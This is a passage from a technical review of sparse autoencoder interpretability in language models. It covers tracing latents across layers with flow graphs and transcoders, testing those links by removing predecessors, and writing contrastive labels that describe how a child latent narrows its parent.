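A large entry means that latent $i$ tends to push latent $j$ toward firing. On GPT-2 Small, a latent's five strongest links made up an average of 0.21 of its total link strength, ignoring signs, for ordinary SAEs, 0.35 for crosscoders and 0.50 for the new method. The fraction was lowest, at 0.19, for dictionaries forced to share one encoder across all layers, so giving latents the same index at every layer is not enough to make them correspond.

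The new method scores high partly because its training target rewards nearly what the score measures, as Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge. A strong link also doesn't guarantee that two latents match. In a preliminary check, a language model compared descriptions of latents and their strongest successors without being told which method had produced them. It judged the pairs consistent more often for the new method than for SAEs trained to preserve the studied model's output. In GPT-2 Large, a latent for praise such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while a latent for reported speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it.

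## Tracing a latent through many layers

Most public dictionaries have no links between layers because each was trained separately, so tracing a latent means searching for its predecessor at each layer in turn. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) does this with a flow graph, which links a latent to its closest predecessors, layer by layer. Like SAE Match, the method needs only the dictionaries' weights. It also compares the latent with the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers, so it can suggest where a latent came from as well as which earlier latent resembles it.

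### Building a flow graph

The search starts from one latent in the residual stream after some layer, with decoder direction $d$. Its possible predecessors are in three dictionaries: the one for the residual stream after the previous layer ($R$), and the ones for the current layer's MLP output ($M$) and attention output ($A$). In each dictionary, the algorithm finds the direction closest to $d$ and records the cosine as a score:

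$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \cos\big(d,\, d_k^{(P)}\big), \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\}$$

The trace then moves to the closest latent in the previous residual stream and repeats the search, down to layer 0. The MLP and attention latents remain as side branches. With 16,384 latents per dictionary, tracing a latent back through 25 layers takes very little computation, about 1.2 million dot products.

Laptev and colleagues search backward because a forward search from layer 6 would miss a latent that first forms at layer 7. They match one layer at a time because meanings change too much between distant layers to compare latents directly, although a chain of matches becomes less accurate with each step. They could not use Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries, whose inputs are 2,048-dimensional vectors taken before the attention output rejoins the 2,304-dimensional residual stream, so they trained their own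 for Gemma 2 2B.

The three scores together have four readings:

| Reading | Residual score | MLP and attention scores | Likely history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | High | Both low | The previous layer already had the latent |
| Processed | High | At least one high | A sublayer changed or strengthened an existing latent |
| Newly formed | Low | At least one high | A sublayer created the latent |
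| Unexplained | Low | Both low | No single predecessor is close |

The cutoffs for high and low scores depend on the layer. "Processed" also covers two different histories. If the residual and MLP scores are both 0.9, the two predecessors must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other, so the MLP is mostly adding to a direction that was already there. If the two predecessors are perpendicular, their squared scores add up to at most 1, and the latent is a mixture of old and new content. Comparing the predecessors with each other would distinguish the two cases.

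An unexplained latent need not have appeared from nothing. It may combine several earlier directions, none of them close to it alone.

### The particle-physics graph

The main published example starts from latent 14548 at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia labels this latent as particle physics and the parameters of the standard model. The path from it also includes one step forward to layer 25. The table shortens the labels along the path and omits MLP latents that scored below 0.25.

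| Layers | Residual-stream latents | MLP latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in families | Quotation marks and dialogue |
| 1 | Metaphors and scientific terms | Astronomical phenomena |
| 2–6 | Survey data, study results, particle physics, mathematical notation, dark matter | – |
| 7 | Particle physics measurements | Datasets and classification |
| 8–16 | Particle physics measurements, W and Z bosons, quarks | – |
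| 17 | Gauge bosons and their interactions | Gauge theories |
| 18–19 | Particle physics, scientific measurements | – |
| 20–24 | The standard model, fundamental physics, theory | Quantum mechanics, performance metrics, gauge symmetries, theoretical physics |
| 25 | Measurements and the standard model | – |

The residual labels stay close to the starting topic from layer 24 back to layer 18. The MLP latents attached at layers 20 to 24 mostly concern theory, which fits the theoretical emphasis of the later labels. The exception is the latent at layer 21, which concerns performance metrics.

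At layer 17, the residual score is 0.48 and the MLP score is 0.79. The residual predecessor concerns particle physics experiments and the MLP predecessor concerns gauge theories, so Laptev and colleagues read this latent as processed, with the MLP adding theory to an experimental theme. If the two predecessors are roughly perpendicular, they account for 23% and 62% of the latent's squared length, or 85% together. However, the theme of gauge bosons was not new at this layer, since the layer-11 label already mentions W and Z bosons, which are gauge bosons.

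From layer 16 back to layer 8, the residual scores are high and the MLP scores are low, so the latent seems to have been carried over with small changes. At layer 7, the residual score drops to 0.30 and the MLP score is 0.82. The researchers again call the latent "processed" because they think the MLP made a vague theme of experimentation more specific to measurement. But a cosine of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the squared length, so "newly formed" seems to fit better.

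Everything before layer 7 depends on that link. The earlier labels move from dark matter to mathematical notation, back to particle physics, and eventually to family relationships. A nearest-neighbor search always returns a latent, so these may have little to do with the one at layer 24. When the same researchers built graphs for steering, they cut them wherever the residual score fell below 0.5, which would cut this graph at layer 17.

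Another graph from Laptev and colleagues starts from a layer-12 latent for mentions of London. Other researchers had found that strengthening this latent too much made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. The latent's predecessors in the first half of the model have labels related to fashion, which Laptev and colleagues take as an explanation for this side effect. The explanation is plausible, but they knew the steering result before they interpreted the graph. A stronger test would be to predict the side effects of steering from a set of graphs before running the experiments.

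### Scores and joint firing

To check the scores against text, Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four collections: general web pages, short synthetic stories, mathematical texts and Python code. They picked five random tokens per sample. For every active latent at every layer, they recorded which of its three closest predecessors were active on the same token. They sorted the cases into eight groups, one for each combination of active and inactive predecessors.

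If the scores track whether predecessors fire, cases with an active attention predecessor should have higher attention scores than cases without one. The researchers compared the scores of every pair of groups, at each layer and in each collection, and counted the differences with a p-value below 0.001. The attention scores of the "MLP only" and "MLP and attention" groups differed at this level in every test.

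Residual scores also differed between these two groups in 67% of tests, and MLP scores in 72%, although the residual predecessor was inactive in both groups and the MLP predecessor was active in both. Each collection had 1,250 tokens, with many latents active on each token, so even small differences could pass the test. The scores and joint firing are clearly related, but the test does not show how well a score predicts joint firing for any one latent.

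The largest group contained latents with no active predecessor. Some of these cases may be stray firings, and others may be wrong matches. A latent can change groups from token to token. For example, latents in the "attention only" group had a 0.45 probability of also appearing in the "residual and attention" group. The scores never change, so they can at best describe a latent's usual history.

The mix of groups suggested three ranges of layers in Gemma 2 2B. In layers 0 to 5, the mix was unstable, and many latents had no active predecessor or only a residual one. In layers 6 to 15, it was fairly stable. From layer 16 on, more latents had only a residual predecessor, and after layer 18 fewer had only an MLP predecessor, so later layers seem to form fewer new latents. The Llama Scope dictionaries divided similarly, into layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31, but attention played a much larger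 role. The researchers suspect that their attention dictionaries for Gemma were poorly trained.

The late rise in carried-over latents differs from the pattern in GPT-2 Small, where Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover in the later layers. They required a correlation of about 0.95, whereas here a predecessor only had to be active on the same token. The models also differ, so the two findings may not conflict.

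### Removing a predecessor

The next test was whether removing a predecessor switches the later latent off. Laptev and colleagues used 35 web texts, five tokens from each, and layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled up to 25 active latents for each combination of layer and token, for a total of 13,106. Where a latent had an active predecessor, they subtracted that predecessor's contribution from the model's activations and let the model continue:

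$$h' = h - a_p\,d_p$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at the predecessor's site, $a_p$ is the predecessor's activation, and $d_p$ is its decoder direction. The researchers recorded how often the later latent switched off and by what fraction its activation fell.

One experiment compared four choices of predecessor: the closest match, all five closest matches, a random one of those five, and the match from a one-to-one permutation. Removing the random choice switched off the later latent much less often than removing the closest match, so the order of the candidates is informative even among the top five. Removing all five worked about as well as removing only the closest one when the predecessor was in the MLP or attention output, but the results differed when a residual predecessor was active together with another.

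For MLP predecessors, simple algebra explains much of this. The model adds the MLP output directly to the residual stream, where the later latent's encoder reads it. Removing the predecessor lowers the encoder's input to that latent by exactly

$$a_p\,(e_t \cdot d_p)$$

where $e_t$ is the later latent's encoder vector. Suppose the latent has an input of 5 and a threshold of 3, and the predecessor has an activation of 4. If $e_t \cdot d_p$ is 0.8, the input falls by 3.2 to 1.8, and the latent switches off. If it is 0.3, the input falls only to 3.8, and the latent stays on. Encoder and decoder vectors often point in similar directions, so a high decoder cosine makes a large drop likely. The MLP result is therefore partly a check on the weights. The test is more demanding for residual predecessors, because attention and the MLP still run afterward and can restore what was missing.

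Removing a predecessor reduced a latent's activation more when it was the only active one than when there were several. When residual and MLP predecessors were both active, removing the residual one often switched off the MLP one too, which suggests that the MLP one had depended on it. In most cases with several predecessors, switching off the latent required removing all of them. Many latents stayed on even after all their known predecessors were removed, so the graph had missed some of their causes. The removal test excluded latents with no active predecessor, the largest group in the firing test, so its success rates do not apply to latents in general.

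In a steering experiment, adjusting latents along flow graphs at several layers suppressed a scientific theme better than adjusting only the graphs' starting latents.

### Similar, correlated or causal

An edge in a flow graph means two latents have similar decoder directions. An edge in a correlation graph means they tend to fire on the same tokens, and a causal edge means removing the earlier latent changes the later one. The three can disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer-8 latent for France fires on the names of French cities because the layer-8 MLP reads a city's name and writes the country. The table compares this latent with three layer-7 latents on tokens that mention Paris.

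| Layer-7 latent | Direction | Firing on "Paris" | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rarely active latent for France | Similar | No | None |
| City names | Different | Yes | Small |
| Paris | Different | Yes | The France latent switches off |

A flow graph would include the first latent even though, like some of the latents in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, it rarely fires. A correlation graph could include both of the others, but we have to remove latents to see that only the Paris latent matters.

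Balcells and colleagues tried comparing decoder vectors by cosine similarity on GPT-2 Small, but dropped the method after unpromising early results. They suggest that the residual stream may organize its content differently from layer to layer, in which case different directions would represent similar meanings.

Droste and colleagues' experiments on Pythia 160M resemble the Paris example on a large scale. In most of their strong triples of a residual latent, an MLP latent and a later target, the target's direction was moderately similar to the MLP latent's and nearly perpendicular to the residual latent's. Lowering the cosine cutoff from 0.7 to 0.4 would still miss 62.1% of the strong triples.

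A flow graph might attach the MLP latent but leave out the residual latent that helped activate it, which can be an important omission. In a separate test on the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, removing the residual latent changed the MLP latent by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of pairs. On Gemma 3 4B, the 30,000 candidates with the highest cosine between MLP latent and target included 68.2% of the strong effects found. Ranking by the cosine between residual latent and target recovered only 13.8%. Comparing directions is therefore much better for identifying which MLP latent wrote the target than for identifying what caused it to do so.

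### Multiplying decoder by encoder

A fourth kind of edge is the product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder vector, which Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin used to score their linked dictionaries. It measures how strongly the later latent reads what the earlier one writes.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this product with transcoders. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the effect of an earlier latent on a later one depends on which of the MLP's neurons are active, so it changes with every input. A transcoder replaces those neurons with its own latents. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ on the same token is then

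$$f_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

The first factor depends on the text, but the second is fixed once training ends. A researcher can therefore look up which sources a latent reads from in general, then check how much each one contributed on a particular token. Information from earlier tokens arrives through attention, so the product for those sources also includes a matrix and a weight that depends on the text.

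To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what latent 355 in a layer-8 transcoder for GPT-2 Small responds to, without reading any text that activates it. On one token, the strongest contributions came from latents for semicolons on the same token and from latents for surnames, years and an opening parenthesis on earlier tokens. They guessed that the latent fires on semicolons inside citations, and its activating texts confirmed this, with examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The citation latent seems to be assembled from earlier latents that each mean something else, whereas a search by decoder cosine would look for an earlier latent that resembles it.

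Large products can also be meaningless, because directions in the residual stream overlap and latents that never occur together can still have a strong connection in the weights. In the one-layer model studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The size of a connection was only weakly related to how much it helped, and removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the training loss by only 0.01 nats. For some latents, though, the largest connections were also the most useful.

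One correction is to give more weight to connections between latents that fire together:

$$V_{ij}' = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i\,f_j]}{\mathbb{E}[f_j]}\; d_i \cdot e_j$$

If the two latents never fire on the same token, the corrected weight is zero. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that corrected weights can differ greatly from the originals and depend on the dataset. A corrected weight is therefore a mix of a weight edge and a correlation edge, and anyone who reports it needs to name the dataset as well as the dictionaries.

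### Splitting within a site, specialization across layers

If a wide and a narrow dictionary come from the same site, the wide dictionary's "Monday" latent and the narrow dictionary's weekday latent need another kind of edge, because the model does no computation between them. The weekday latent doesn't turn into the Monday latent or cause it to fire.

Specialization across layers can involve a real change in the model. In GPT-2 Small, Balcells and colleagues found a layer-5 latent that fires on "special" in several contexts and a related layer-7 latent that fires on "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. The two layers of attention and MLPs between them could have added the context that separates titles from other uses. The researchers have no theory of how this happens.

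The tests for edges between layers can mislead at a single site. Subtracting the weekday latent's contribution from an activation would lower the Monday latent's input, because both encoders read the same vector. It would look like a causal edge, although neither latent acts on the other. The decoder–encoder product fails in the opposite way when parent and child share a dictionary. In an idealized case, Cao and colleagues derive the child's encoder vector as

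$$e_c \approx d_c - k\,d_p$$

where $k$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions. The child's encoder subtracts what the parent already supplies, so $e_c \cdot d_p$ is close to zero. A real parent and child would then have about the same product as two unrelated latents.

Apparent specialization may also be splitting. The layer-7 dictionary might have divided "special" into several latents while the layer-5 dictionary happened not to, even if the model represents the word the same way at both layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an example of splitting in GPT-2 Small, where a position attribute with only two values is spread across at least ten latents. Each latent fires on a small set of prompts with no recognizable theme.

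Varying width and layer separately would help to tell splitting from specialization. If a wider dictionary at layer 5 already has a latent for "Special" in official titles, the model made the distinction by that layer, and the apparent change between layers came from the dictionaries. If no dictionary at layer 5 has such a latent, but even a narrow one at layer 7 does, specialization becomes more likely. Researchers could also train a classifier on the layer-5 activations to check whether the distinction is there but the dictionaries missed it. Gemma Scope 2 has two widths at every layer, so researchers can compare dictionaries of both widths at any two layers without training new SAEs.

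A diagram that links latents across both widths and layers should use a different kind of line for each and label each latent with its site and width. Otherwise, a path from a weekday latent in a narrow dictionary to a Monday latent in a wide one, and then to a latent in the next layer, would look like two steps of computation when the model performed at most one.

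## Writing a label that says how a child narrows its parent

A chain of matched latents is hard to follow if each label is written independently of the one before it. Balcells and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 Small that passes through six layers almost unchanged. The table gives the label that GPT-3.5 wrote at each layer and the latent's correlation with its counterpart in the next layer.

| Layer | Correlation with the next layer | Label |
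|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | Terms related to panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 0.99 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | 0.99 | Instances of the word "panic" |
| 3 | 0.99 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress |
| 4 | 0.98 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis |
| 5 | 0.96 | Words related to the concept of panic |

The latents' activations were nearly the same between neighboring layers, but their labels suggest that a general latent for anxiety narrowed to one word, then broadened to distress and crisis. GPT-3.5 labeled each latent separately, without access to the description it had given nearly the same activations one layer earlier.

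Small changes can still add up over a chain. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations after subtracting each list's average, and the angles between successive lists can add. Over the five links from layer 0 to layer 5, the correlation between the two ends could fall to about 0.64. Anyone who wants to give the whole chain one label should compare the ends directly.

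### Different latents with the same label

Labeling latents separately also causes the opposite problem, where different latents get the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyzed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labeled by hand. The researchers had used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents at 18 sites. Identifying one latent out of 722 takes 9.5 bits, and a label supplied 6.65 bits on average. The remaining uncertainty is about the same as when choosing among seven equally likely latents.

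Some of this sharing is harmless. If a latent for plural nouns passes unchanged through several layers, it should keep its label. The collection also has many latents for a few grammatical topics, so the rate in a whole dictionary could differ. The ten latents labeled "she" and the nine labeled "he" are better evidence of a problem, because each group comes from a single site and cannot consist of copies from different layers.

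The people who wrote these labels often knew more than the labels show. They added notes to 70 latents, and 39 of the notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Notes on the "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages and position as the object of a preposition. Others mention words that the latent predicts, such as "are" and "were". A reader would need these details, which a three-word label leaves out, to tell the latents apart.

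Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that labels written by language models are often too broad as well. For example, Neuronpedia's label for a latent in a Qwen3 4B dictionary describes English contractions with "n't", but Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate it and concluded that it responds to "can't". Neuronpedia's label for a latent in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary describes code for web development, but He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, found that HTML text written to fit this label did not activate the latent, while text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

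Either broad label would be reasonable for a parent, but a narrow latent needs a more exact one. *FADE* (2025) points out that text based on a slightly inaccurate description may still activate a latent in a small SAE but fail to activate its counterpart in a larger one.

### Parent concept, restricted by condition

A contrastive label for a child can combine the parent's concept with the condition that separates the child's cases from the parent's other cases. The label for a Monday latent would be "days of the week, restricted to Monday".

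This form comes from definition by genus and differentia, which goes back to Aristotle. The genus is the broader kind, and the differentia distinguishes one member of that kind from the others. In the traditional definition of a human as a rational animal, "animal" is the genus and "rational" is the differentia.

In set notation, let $\theta_p$ be the cases on which the parent fires, $\theta_c$ the cases on which the child fires, and $K$ all the cases that meet the condition. The label then claims that

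$$\theta_c \approx \theta_p \cap K$$

The condition can be short because it only has to be right in the cases where the parent fires. "After a negative contraction" would be too broad a label by itself, because thousands of words can follow "don't". Added to the parent's label, "the word 'stop'", it identifies a latent that fires on "don't stop" but not on "bus stop". The condition can concern the word, its context, its position or the words the model predicts next, and McCann's examples include the last three.

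Language models may represent specific concepts in a similar way. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build on earlier evidence that the vector for a specific concept is a sum:

$$\text{corgi} = \text{dog} + (\text{corgi} \mid \text{dog})$$

The second term represents what makes something a corgi, given that it is a dog. This decomposition is the closest parallel in the literature to labeling a child with its parent and a condition, but it describes directions, and a label also has to predict when the latent fires.

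A contrastive label is misleading when the supposed parent is not a more general version of the child. For example, Cao and colleagues' time latent has a false child that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The child's contrastive label would be "expressions of time, restricted to political parties". Because this label makes no sense, it exposes a bad link that an ordinary label such as "political parties" would hide.

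Such links may be common. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) classifies links between latents that appear to contain one another. In one part of its graph, 99.6% of 916 links were predictive, meaning that one latent helps predict where another fires without being a more general version of it. Elsewhere in the graph, 95.2% of 3,409 links were predictive.

These figures are probably too high, because the test for a true hierarchical link is strict and requires the two latents to share at least four of their eight top tokens. If a weekday latent's top eight tokens include all seven days, it can share at most two with a latent that fires only on forms of "Monday", so the test would count a real narrowing as predictive. Even so, the labeler needs the option of rejecting the parent.

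### The evidence a label writer needs

The procedure below is a proposal. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of labels for language-model SAEs that were written with the parent as input. The closest published method is for images. *CFM* (2026) names a latent by comparing its decoder direction $d_i$ with the vector $T(v)$ for each word $v$ in a vocabulary, and picking the closest:

$$l_i = \arg\max_v \cos\big(d_i,\, T(v)\big)$$

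This worked well for general concepts but failed for specific ones. The method therefore shifts a child's vector by its parent's vector before choosing a word. The resulting names were closer than random names to human labels, and a language model judged them more accurate. But each latent gets only a name, so readers still have to work out how the child differs from its parent.

To write the condition in words, a person or language model needs texts on which the child fires, texts on which the parent fires but the child doesn't, texts for each sibling, and the parent's label.

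An ordinary labeling prompt needs little change to show how a child latent narrows its parent. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a language model ten documents that activate a latent and ten that do not, and asks for a property that only the first ten have. If the second ten are random text, "days of the week" is a good answer for a Monday latent. If they are texts that activate the weekday latent but not the Monday latent, "days of the week" no longer separates the groups, and the model has to give a more specific answer.

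These parent-only texts should include some that activate the parent strongly. If most of them contained only weak, stray activations, such as the time latent's response to "Republican", the most obvious difference between the two sets would be that the child's texts mention a time. The model would then return the parent's concept as the condition.

The two groups should also be similar in other ways. If all the Monday texts came from sports reports and all the parent-only texts from recipes, the label "in sports reports" would separate them perfectly, even if it were wrong. Choosing pairs with similar wording, such as "Monday's vote" and "Friday's vote", makes this mistake less likely.

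Siblings need their own texts because a random sample can miss a rare sibling. Suppose a wide dictionary has a latent for "Friday" and another for "Good Friday", and the first does not fire where the second does. If "Good Friday" makes up 2% of the parent-only cases, ten random parent-only texts have an 82% chance of including none. The label would then be "days of the week, restricted to Friday", with no exception for "Good Friday".

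If absorption keeps the parent from firing alongside its children, a matching latent in a narrower dictionary can show which texts belong to the general concept.

The instruction should be to find a condition that holds for the child's texts but fails for the parent-only texts and for sibling texts where the child does not fire. The model should not repeat the parent's label, and should answer "no condition found" if nothing fits. That answer could mean that the match is wrong, the two latents are nearly the same, or their difference does not show up in the text. In the last case, the output tokens that each latent promotes may help.

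### An illustration with days of the week

This example uses invented texts and labels to show how the procedure would work on a weekday latent and its children, like those in GPT-2 Small.

The first step is to check the parent's label. Suppose the parent fires on "closed on Tuesday", "Sunday lunch" and "since Friday", but not on "yesterday", "March" or "at noon". The label "names of days of the week" fits these texts, while "expressions of time" is too broad.

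The next step is to compare each child's texts with the parent-only texts:

| Latent | Fires on | Does not fire on, although the parent does | Finished label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | "Monday's vote", "a Monday in June" | "Friday's vote", "a Sunday in June" | Names of days of the week, restricted to Monday |
| Child B | "Saturday night", "Sunday lunch" | "Wednesday night", "Monday lunch" | Names of days of the week, restricted to the weekend |
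| Child C | The second "Monday" in a text | The first "Monday" in a text, and every other day | Names of days of the week, restricted to repeated mentions of Monday |

With random texts for comparison, children A and C would probably both get the label "Monday". The parent-only texts for C include first mentions of "Monday", which rules out that label for C. A real example may be the GPT-2 latent that one model labeled "days of the week" and a newer model described as repeated mentions of "Monday".

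If A and C are in the same dictionary and A also fires on repeated mentions, A is the closer parent, and C's label should be "Monday, restricted to repeated mentions". If A doesn't fire where C does, A's label needs an exception and becomes "names of days of the week, restricted to Monday, except repeated mentions".

Siblings can also overlap. If the dictionary has a Saturday latent as well as child B, both fire on "Saturday night". Both labels should cover that text, because inventing a difference there would make at least one of them wrong.

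### Labels for other relations

"Restricted to" works for a child that covers part of its parent's cases. Other relations need other forms:

| Relation | What the label should give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The parent's concept and the condition | Days of the week, restricted to Monday |
| Composition | Both parents, and the fact that both are required | Blue and square, only where both apply |
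| Parent with absorbed exceptions | The general concept and the main cases it misses | Words that start with S, except "short" and its variants |
| Unchanged latent at a later layer | The same label, with the range of layers | The word "panic", layers 0 to 5 |
| Latent specialized by context across layers | The earlier concept, the new context and both layers | The word "evidence" (layer 2), restricted to court cases (layer 4) |
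| Novel latent with no parent | An ordinary label and the dictionary searched for a parent | The phrase "make sure", no parent found at width 768 |

A composition may be easier to read if the label starts with a plain name. In one of Balcells and colleagues' examples, a layer-2 latent for lamb has two close neighbors at layer 1. One fires on references to animals, specifically sheep, and the other on the word "Lamb" with certain additions. "Lamb, where the sheep latent and the 'Lamb' latent both fire" is easier to understand than the two labels joined by "and". As with the Estonia latent, the label needs to be checked on texts where both neighbors fire.

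Children of a single parent sometimes have names that look like compositions. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent with children such as "punctuation mark and comma". Every comma is a punctuation mark, so these children narrow their parent, and a label like "punctuation marks, restricted to commas" makes that clearer. A composition such as "blue and square" is different because each property can occur without the other.

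For absorption, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives a definition that translates directly into an exception. If $C$ is the set of cases that belong to the child's concept and $\theta_p$ is the set on which the parent fires, the absorbed cases are those in $C$ but outside $\theta_p$:

$$E = C \cap \theta_p^{\,c}$$

The parent's label should name only the largest groups in $E$, since many specific latents can each absorb a few words and a complete list could be very long. The absorbing latent's label should also mention its extra role. In the first-letter experiment, removing the latent for "short" also removed information that the word starts with S, so the label "variants of the word 'short'" describes when the latent fires but only part of what it does.

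An exception may not hold in a dictionary with a different L0, so it should not carry over automatically when someone reuses a label.

For an unchanged latent, one label written from texts sampled at every layer in the chain may work best. For "panic", this could have prevented all six labels from drifting toward anxiety or crisis. If the latent's correlation with the start of the chain falls too low, it needs to be compared again and perhaps relabeled.

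The label for a latent specialized by context needs to name both layers, so that readers do not mistake the latent for a child produced by splitting at one site.

A latent that is novel in SAE stitching can still have a parent, so "novel" does not mean "no parent". The "no parent" form is for latents that fail the tests for parenthood, and a low cosine similarity is not enough to justify it.

### When the parent's label is wrong

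When a child's label is built from its parent's, a mistake in the parent's label spreads to all its children. Balcells and colleagues found a layer-0 latent that GPT-3.5 had labeled "words related to padding or cushioning", although it fires on the words "pad" and "pads". If a wider dictionary had a child of this latent that fires on "launch pad", the child's label could become "words related to padding or cushioning, restricted to rocket launches", in which the restriction is right but the part taken from the parent is wrong.

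If the weekday parent's label were wrong, its ten children's labels would be wrong too, making eleven wrong labels in total. Errors also build up with depth. If each label in a hierarchy adds an independent 10% chance of a mistake, only 73% of labels at the third level are free of errors.

An overly narrow parent label can be easy to spot because it makes the child's label contradictory. If the labeling model was given only the parent's strongest activations, and all of them were on the word "Friday", it might label the parent "Friday", and the child's label would be "Friday, restricted to Monday". An overly broad parent label is harder to notice. "Expressions of time, restricted to Monday" is true of the child, but it wrongly implies that the parent activates on expressions of time in general.

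Whoever writes the labels should write the parent's first and check that it fits texts from every child. The database should store the parent's number and the child's condition separately and combine them only for display, so that correcting the parent's label also corrects it in every child's label.

The third precaution is to compare the labels of closely matched latents. The "pad" latent had a correlation of 0.99 with a layer-1 latent whose label described objects with flat surfaces, and the researchers found the mistake because the two labels disagreed. They found in the same way that a supposedly geographical latent fires on the letters "ria", and that a latent supposedly for names followed by a country or position fires on "aur". They suggest that automated labeling could include this check.

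### What existing methods provide

In hierarchical SAEs, parents and children are already linked. In Muchane and colleagues' design, each general latent has its own small set of sublatents. For example, a latent for US states has a sublatent for Midwestern states, a description that combines a general term ("states") with a restriction ("Midwestern"). A latent for question words has sublatents for "What", "Where" and "Who".

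In other examples, some sublatents are not types of the thing their parent represents. A latent for airports has sublatents for US airports, the token "airport" and the size of airports, and only the first is a type of airport. A latent for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford, which is a place in the Bay Area. The contrastive form still works if the parent's label describes texts instead of things. For example, "text about airports, restricted to their size" makes sense, but "airports, restricted to their size" does not.

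Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, link latents across four dictionaries, from 2,048 to 16,384 latents wide, and give examples with human-written labels. A latent for science, technology and research has a child for scientific disciplines. That child has one child for words like "science" and "scientists" and another for the names of disciplines, such as biology. The label "scientific disciplines, restricted to their names" is enough for the last of these if readers can look up the parent, and repeating every ancestor would make it very long. To avoid forcing some of the worst matches into a hierarchy, the method leaves the 20% of candidates with the weakest links without a parent.

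These descriptions illustrate the hierarchies. Muchane and colleagues measured reconstruction, absorption and consistency across languages, but did not test whether someone could use the descriptions to tell a child from its parent or siblings.

Two other approaches write better labels for individual latents. SAGE, which uses GPT-5 in several roles, first proposes four explanations based on the ten texts that activate a latent most strongly. It then tests each explanation by writing new texts and measuring the latent's activation on them. Based on the results, it accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or runs another test. The resulting labels can include useful exclusions, such as that ordinary uses of "lock" and "unlock" do not activate a latent that responds to locks in computer code.

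Han and colleagues tested 120 latents, ten at each of four layers in three models. They measured how reliably text written from a label activates the latent. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, SAGE's labels scored 0.67 and Neuronpedia's scored 0.12. When they used the labels to predict activations on existing text, the scores were closer, at 0.68 and 0.52, and at one layer of Qwen3 4B the two methods tied at 0.65.

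The first measure penalizes labels that are too broad but not ones that are too narrow. If a weekday latent had the label "Monday", every text written from that label would still activate the latent.

SAGE does not receive a latent's parent or siblings, but it could easily use them. In the "can't" example, the rejected explanation about "n't" contractions would make a good parent concept, and the tests on "won't" and "don't" supply the kind of parent-only text that a contrastive label needs. Knowing the parent and siblings would remove the guesswork from choosing tests.

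SAEExplainer trains a language model to label a latent from its decoder direction. It adds the direction $v$ to the model's activation $h$ at a placeholder in the prompt, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\,v$$

The model first trains on Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several candidate labels for each latent, and another model writes texts to fit each candidate. The candidates whose texts activate the latent most strongly become preferred examples for further training. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of texts written from the resulting labels activated the latent, compared with 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels. But the training scores each candidate by its single highest activation, so it can reward a label that covers only the cases that activate the latent most strongly.

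*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also labels decoder directions, but trains only on filtered Neuronpedia labels. Its best version uses Gemma 3 27B and a dictionary of about 262,000 latents at layer 16. Its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% of the time for latents outside the training set, and 64% of the time for a dictionary of about 65,000 latents at the same layer that was not used in training. This transfer helps compare widths, because the same model can label a parent in one dictionary and a child in the other without new text samples. However, agreement with Neuronpedia does not show that a label is correct, and the model could learn to repeat overly broad labels.

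Meng and colleagues also added the directions of two separate latents, which may help with compositions. Latents for rivers and overflowing gave "river overflow", and latents for enthusiasm and coffee gave "love of coffee". These were selected examples, and a single latent that is itself a composition might not give such a clear answer.

Subtracting the parent's direction from the child's and asking the model to describe what remains may not isolate how the child narrows the parent. When Meng and colleagues reversed a direction, the label did not become its opposite. "Lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events" became "dates and years". Subtracting a weekday direction from a Monday direction might therefore add new meaning instead of leaving only "Monday", so any condition found this way would need checking against parent-only texts.

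## Testing whether a label captures the difference

Detection against random texts cannot test a contrastive label, because the label "days of the week" is enough to tell a Monday latent's texts from random ones.

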